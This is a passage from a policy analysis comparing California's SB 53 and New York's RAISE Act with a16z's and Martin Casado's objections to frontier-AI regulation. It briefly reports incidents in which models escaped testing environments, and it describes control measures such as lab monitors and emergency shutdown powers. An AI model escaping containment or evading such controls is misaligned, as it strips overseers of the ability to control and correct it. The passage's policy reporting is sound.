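Other changes in training also weaken the measure. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, the initial stage of training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, including distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention the compute used to train the model that produced those outputs.

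The revenue threshold creates another problem. The working group had warned against thresholds based on developer size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model. Two of Casado's objections conflict here, because the more carefully a law spares small companies, the more likely it is to miss the cheap, dangerous model he described to Krishnan.

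By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. The department can propose criteria based on capabilities, according to the committee's analysis, but only the Legislature can change the definitions. SB 1047 would have let a state agency adjust the compute thresholds. The department must also aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders may have assumed that the law covered models it did not.

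### Development, use and the role of the states

Casado's sixth objection, that rules should start from existing software law and focus on particular uses, still applies because SB 53 regulates development. A company takes on duties by training a model, before anyone has misused it. The law is closer to his view in excluding the risk from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, outside an AI model. This is a test of marginal risk, but it covers only information. CalCompute, if the Legislature funds it, would also support the kind of research he told Ramamurthy he wanted.

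Casado appears not to have commented publicly on SB 53, so all of these verdicts are based on his earlier arguments. His colleague Collin McCune, who leads a16z's government affairs work, said the law has some thoughtful provisions but sets a dangerous precedent.

Four weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, Perault and Ramaswamy made a constitutional argument based on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not acted. Under this doctrine, a court can strike down a state law if the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.

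The test is hard to meet. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, partly because out-of-state farmers could separate their California pork from the rest or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack those choices, because nobody can keep an open-weight model out of one state and companies with free products have no price to raise. They also doubt that required paperwork makes anyone safer, but they accept that states may punish harmful uses of AI within their borders.

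Their examples are New York's RAISE Act, a Colorado law and another California bill, AB 1018, but they do not name SB 53. Part of their argument would apply to SB 53 because, like AB 1018, it is not limited to models developed or sold in California. But they focus mostly on the costs to little tech, and SB 53 imposes no duties on most startups. A court would also have to find that SB 53 is excessively burdensome, although Anthropic says it mostly formalizes what leading companies already do. The argument therefore seems much weaker against SB 53 than against a law that covers small developers.

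Legislators also tried to limit the patchwork. SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and the state can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Anthropic agreed with a16z that federal rules would be better than a patchwork, but it backed SB 53, writing that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington."

### Newsom's 2026 proposal

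California's later actions make McCune's worry about precedent look better founded. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He went much further on November 18, when his office's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as 'Template' for Washington* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the plan would put independent safety monitors inside laboratories.

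These are still proposals. Wolffe (2026) reported on December 1, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them and that Newsom planned to issue an executive order the following week to help agencies prepare. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority."

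SB 53 is a mild law, but proposals for a strict one followed within 14 months, and most of them would impose the kind of duties on developers that Casado opposes. SB 53 may not have caused them. Newsom's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments, along with the federal government's failure to act, and both would have put pressure on California without SB 53. Wiener had also written a stricter bill before SB 53. SB 53 probably made the next step easier, since it gave the state definitions and a reporting office to build on. But because it defines an incident narrowly, California had little to point to when people asked what the law had done about the hack.

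## The RAISE Act and a16z's campaign against it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a stricter bill than SB 53, three months before California finished its own. The vote was 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate, according to the party totals in Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a supporter's close reading of the bill. The sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who has a master's degree in machine learning and spent several years at the data company Palantir. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said he had acted because AI companies weren't living up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

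Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators rewrite it the following year. The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is much less like SB 1047 than the bill that a16z and its allies fought in 2025 was.

### The June bill and the final law

The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A model counted as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, or if the company had distilled it from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

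These companies had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. They could not release a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

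Hochul objected in her signing memo that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June version and replaces it with provisions taken mostly from SB 53.

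| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No |
| Models distilled from frontier models | Count as frontier above $5 million | Count only above 10^26 operations |
| Incident reports due | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
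| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

Frontier developers below the revenue line must still publish the same basic facts as in California and report incidents, but the fines in the table apply only to developers above the line. The rewrite also removed the general duty to have safeguards, the requirement for detailed test records, and the Attorney General's power under the act to seek court orders. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists annual audits and whistleblower protections as removed, but neither was in the text the legislature passed, so they probably come from an earlier draft.

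The change to the definition of a reportable incident was the least noticed but may be the most important. In the June bill, reportable incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape of its weights, or a critical failure of the controls on it, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law copies California's narrower definition, which left the 2026 hack of Hugging Face outside SB 53. The June wording would probably have covered that hack, if the models involved met the compute and cost thresholds.

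New York did add some requirements. Large developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services listing their ownership and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay for a new office in the department that will enforce the law. That office can also write rules, so it could require broader incident reports without new legislation.

### Which of Casado's objections fit the June bill

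Casado's fourth objection, that duties on developers deter open-weight release, applies much better to the June bill than to SB 53. Under the bill, "deploying" a model included making it available for others to copy or modify. Developers had to describe in their protocol how they would test whether modifying the model, or combining it with other software, could increase the risk of critical harm. A company that publishes a model's weights can't watch for misuse and tighten the safeguards later, as it could if it ran the model only on its own servers. It would therefore have had to judge in advance whether anything strangers might do with the weights made the release unreasonably risky, and the bill did not define "unreasonable."

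The AI Alliance (2025), a group representing open-source developers, wrote to legislative leaders on June 10, two days before the Senate vote. In its summary of the letter, it warned that the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open-source models in New York and make developers liable for uses they cannot control. Its members include companies that provide models, so it also has an interest in the bill, but it makes Casado's argument independently of a16z.

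The bill's text doesn't support a claim that strong. The ban covered only models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Harm done by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented the harm. The bill gave victims no new right to sue.

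However, those conditions would have reassured an open-weight developer less than they might seem to. Developers can foresee that people will strip the safeguards from open models, because it happens often, and a court might decide that keeping the weights private was a reasonable security measure. Meta could easily afford a $10 million fine, but it might still worry about whether a release was lawful. Casado's argument against the June bill is therefore reasonable, though it shows that the bill would have deterred open-source releases, not that it would have banned them.

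His fifth objection, about costs to smaller companies, was also stronger. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought several of the bill's central terms were too broad or too vague and that it posed "a real risk to smaller companies." Clark's criticism is useful evidence because Anthropic usually supports such laws and later endorsed SB 53. The sponsors' general answer was that the bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models.

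That answer is good enough for almost every startup, but not for the one in Casado's 2024 example. If that company had spent its entire $104 million chip budget on one model above 10^26 operations, the June bill would have imposed all its duties on the company, and the maximum fine for a first violation would have been more than a third of the company's remaining $26 million. Neither the final law nor SB 53 exposes it to such a fine.

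Transformer pointed out that a threshold based on spending would cover a laboratory that trains large models but sells nothing, as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is thought to do. Such a laboratory's model could be as dangerous as one from a company with billions in revenue. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act exempt such a laboratory from most of their requirements because they define large developers by revenue.

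His complaint about definitions also applied more strongly to the June bill, which didn't require a frontier model to be general-purpose. A trading firm's specialized model could have qualified if it was big and expensive enough. The final law follows California's in covering only general-purpose models.

The June bill was less vulnerable than SB 53 to the third objection, that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Its rule on distilled models could have covered some capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In June 2025 Mowshowitz relayed an estimate from OpenAI's model o3-pro that probably no distilled model yet cost enough to qualify, but that some later would. Hochul's rewrite removed the rule, so New York's law, like California's, can now miss capable models that were trained efficiently.

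Bores also told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies a draft of the bill about a year earlier and a second one before introducing it. He said some had commented in detail, but "venture capital groups in California" had declined to propose real edits and were now spending money to kill the bill. In August 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers. He and Gounardes said in the New York State Senate's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025) that this proved it was "always a lie" to call such safeguards unworkable. The companies' agreement is decent evidence that large companies can comply, but it doesn't address Clark's worry about smaller ones.

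### What a16z and its allies did

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms that includes a16z, did much of the lobbying in New York. It sent legislators a memo opposing RAISE and other AI bills, according to Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). In the memo, the group supported regulating "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but said these bills went much further and threatened New York's position as a place to start companies.

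Transformer found from state records that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. The network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills, including almost $60,000 on Google ads about RAISE that appeared more than 6 million times. Some of its ads on X warned that overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York technology jobs. That warning was exaggerated in the case of RAISE, since hardly any startup in the state would have met the bill's thresholds.

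The sponsors also tended to exaggerate, or at least to give a figure without a breakdown. When Hochul signed the bill, they said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions against it. The sums Transformer traced to the network are far smaller, although other industry groups also lobbied. According to Transformer, Bores also said in June that people from a16z were phoning New York's members of Congress to get them to speak against the bill.

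The firm's clearest written attack on RAISE came from Collin McCune, its head of government affairs. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) wrote that RAISE and California's AB 1018 risked creating barriers comparable to those in SB 1047, which he said banned open source and required impossible audits. The comparison is fair on the release ban, but the June version of RAISE required no audits, and neither SB 1047 nor RAISE banned open source outright.

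McCune's arguments in this essay closely resemble Casado's. Both want rules on the use of AI rather than its development, put the burden of proof on regulators, and criticize precaution. The overlap shows that Casado's arguments fit the firm's position, but it doesn't establish what Casado thought of the bill.

Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, focused on what states have the power to do. He and Jai Ramaswamy had already used RAISE as an example in their essay on interstate commerce. In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, a conversation with Ramaswamy and the law professor Kevin Frazier, Perault said a16z had supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. He understood why state lawmakers felt that it stopped them from doing the job they were elected to do, but he did not accept that inaction by Congress gives a state the right to act in its place.

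Casado himself appears to have said nothing in public about RAISE or Bores. The reporting on the American Innovators Network does not mention him. He did not mention the law in his January 2026 podcast with Perault and Ramaswamy, a month after Hochul signed it.

### Leading the Future and the Bores race

In August 2025 a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), with more than $100 million in initial funding. a16z's co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, later added $25 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, became the group's top target.

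Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that favor AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million for him (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Lasher led 39 percent to 35 percent with 85 percent of the vote counted (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026).

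NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called this one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. It is doubtful how much the group contributed to the win, because observers had expected Lasher to win and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Bloomberg's money brought outside spending against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million, nearly as much as Bores's supporters spent.

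Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, went further in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him close to winning a seat. Calvin is partisan, and $19 million of spending in Bores' support would also have helped, but the attacks clearly made Bores better known.

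The result did little to advance the policy Leading the Future wants. Lasher had co-sponsored RAISE, and after winning he promised to pursue the same kind of AI regulation as Bores. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress had lobbied against RAISE, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a warning to other politicians against leading a push for regulation without the industry's input. One race isn't enough to tell whether politicians heeded the warning.

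The reports on Leading the Future list a16z, Andreessen and Horowitz among its funders, but not Casado. As a general partner at a16z, he has a stake in what the group achieves, but that isn't evidence that he helped choose its targets or approved of the campaign against Bores.

### Do two matching laws make a patchwork?

The patchwork argument is mainly a16z's, since Casado himself objects to uncertainty and to regulating development at all. RAISE is a good test of that argument, because New York was the second state to pass a law on frontier models and could have made companies follow different rules from California's, though in the end it copied them.

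Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) conclude in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that developers of frontier models do not yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted. The details of the two laws support this conclusion. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's ordinary 15-day deadline, and one safety framework should largely serve for both states. The remaining burdens are a registration, a fee and higher fines for repeated violations. These apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so startups face almost no added burden.

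But the match may not last. Cooley warns that New York's power to write new rules could create further differences, and the standards and shutdown powers that Newsom proposed in November 2026 would take California well beyond the law New York copied. The match also covers only laws on frontier models. Most of the startups a16z speaks for will never train one, so they have more to fear from conflicting state rules on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination or child safety, and RAISE offers little evidence about those.

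The June version of the RAISE Act would have given companies a second, stricter set of rules, and Hochul pushed to bring it into line with SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that many people saw the change as a concession to the technology industry. If it was, the campaign against RAISE helped prevent the patchwork of state laws that its backers had warned about.

a16z also argues that a single large state could end up setting the rules for the whole country, and New York's decision to adopt California's text is a step in that direction. Consistency between states would do little to change Casado's position, because he demands proof of marginal risk before governments regulate development, whether they do so through one national rule or fifty different ones.
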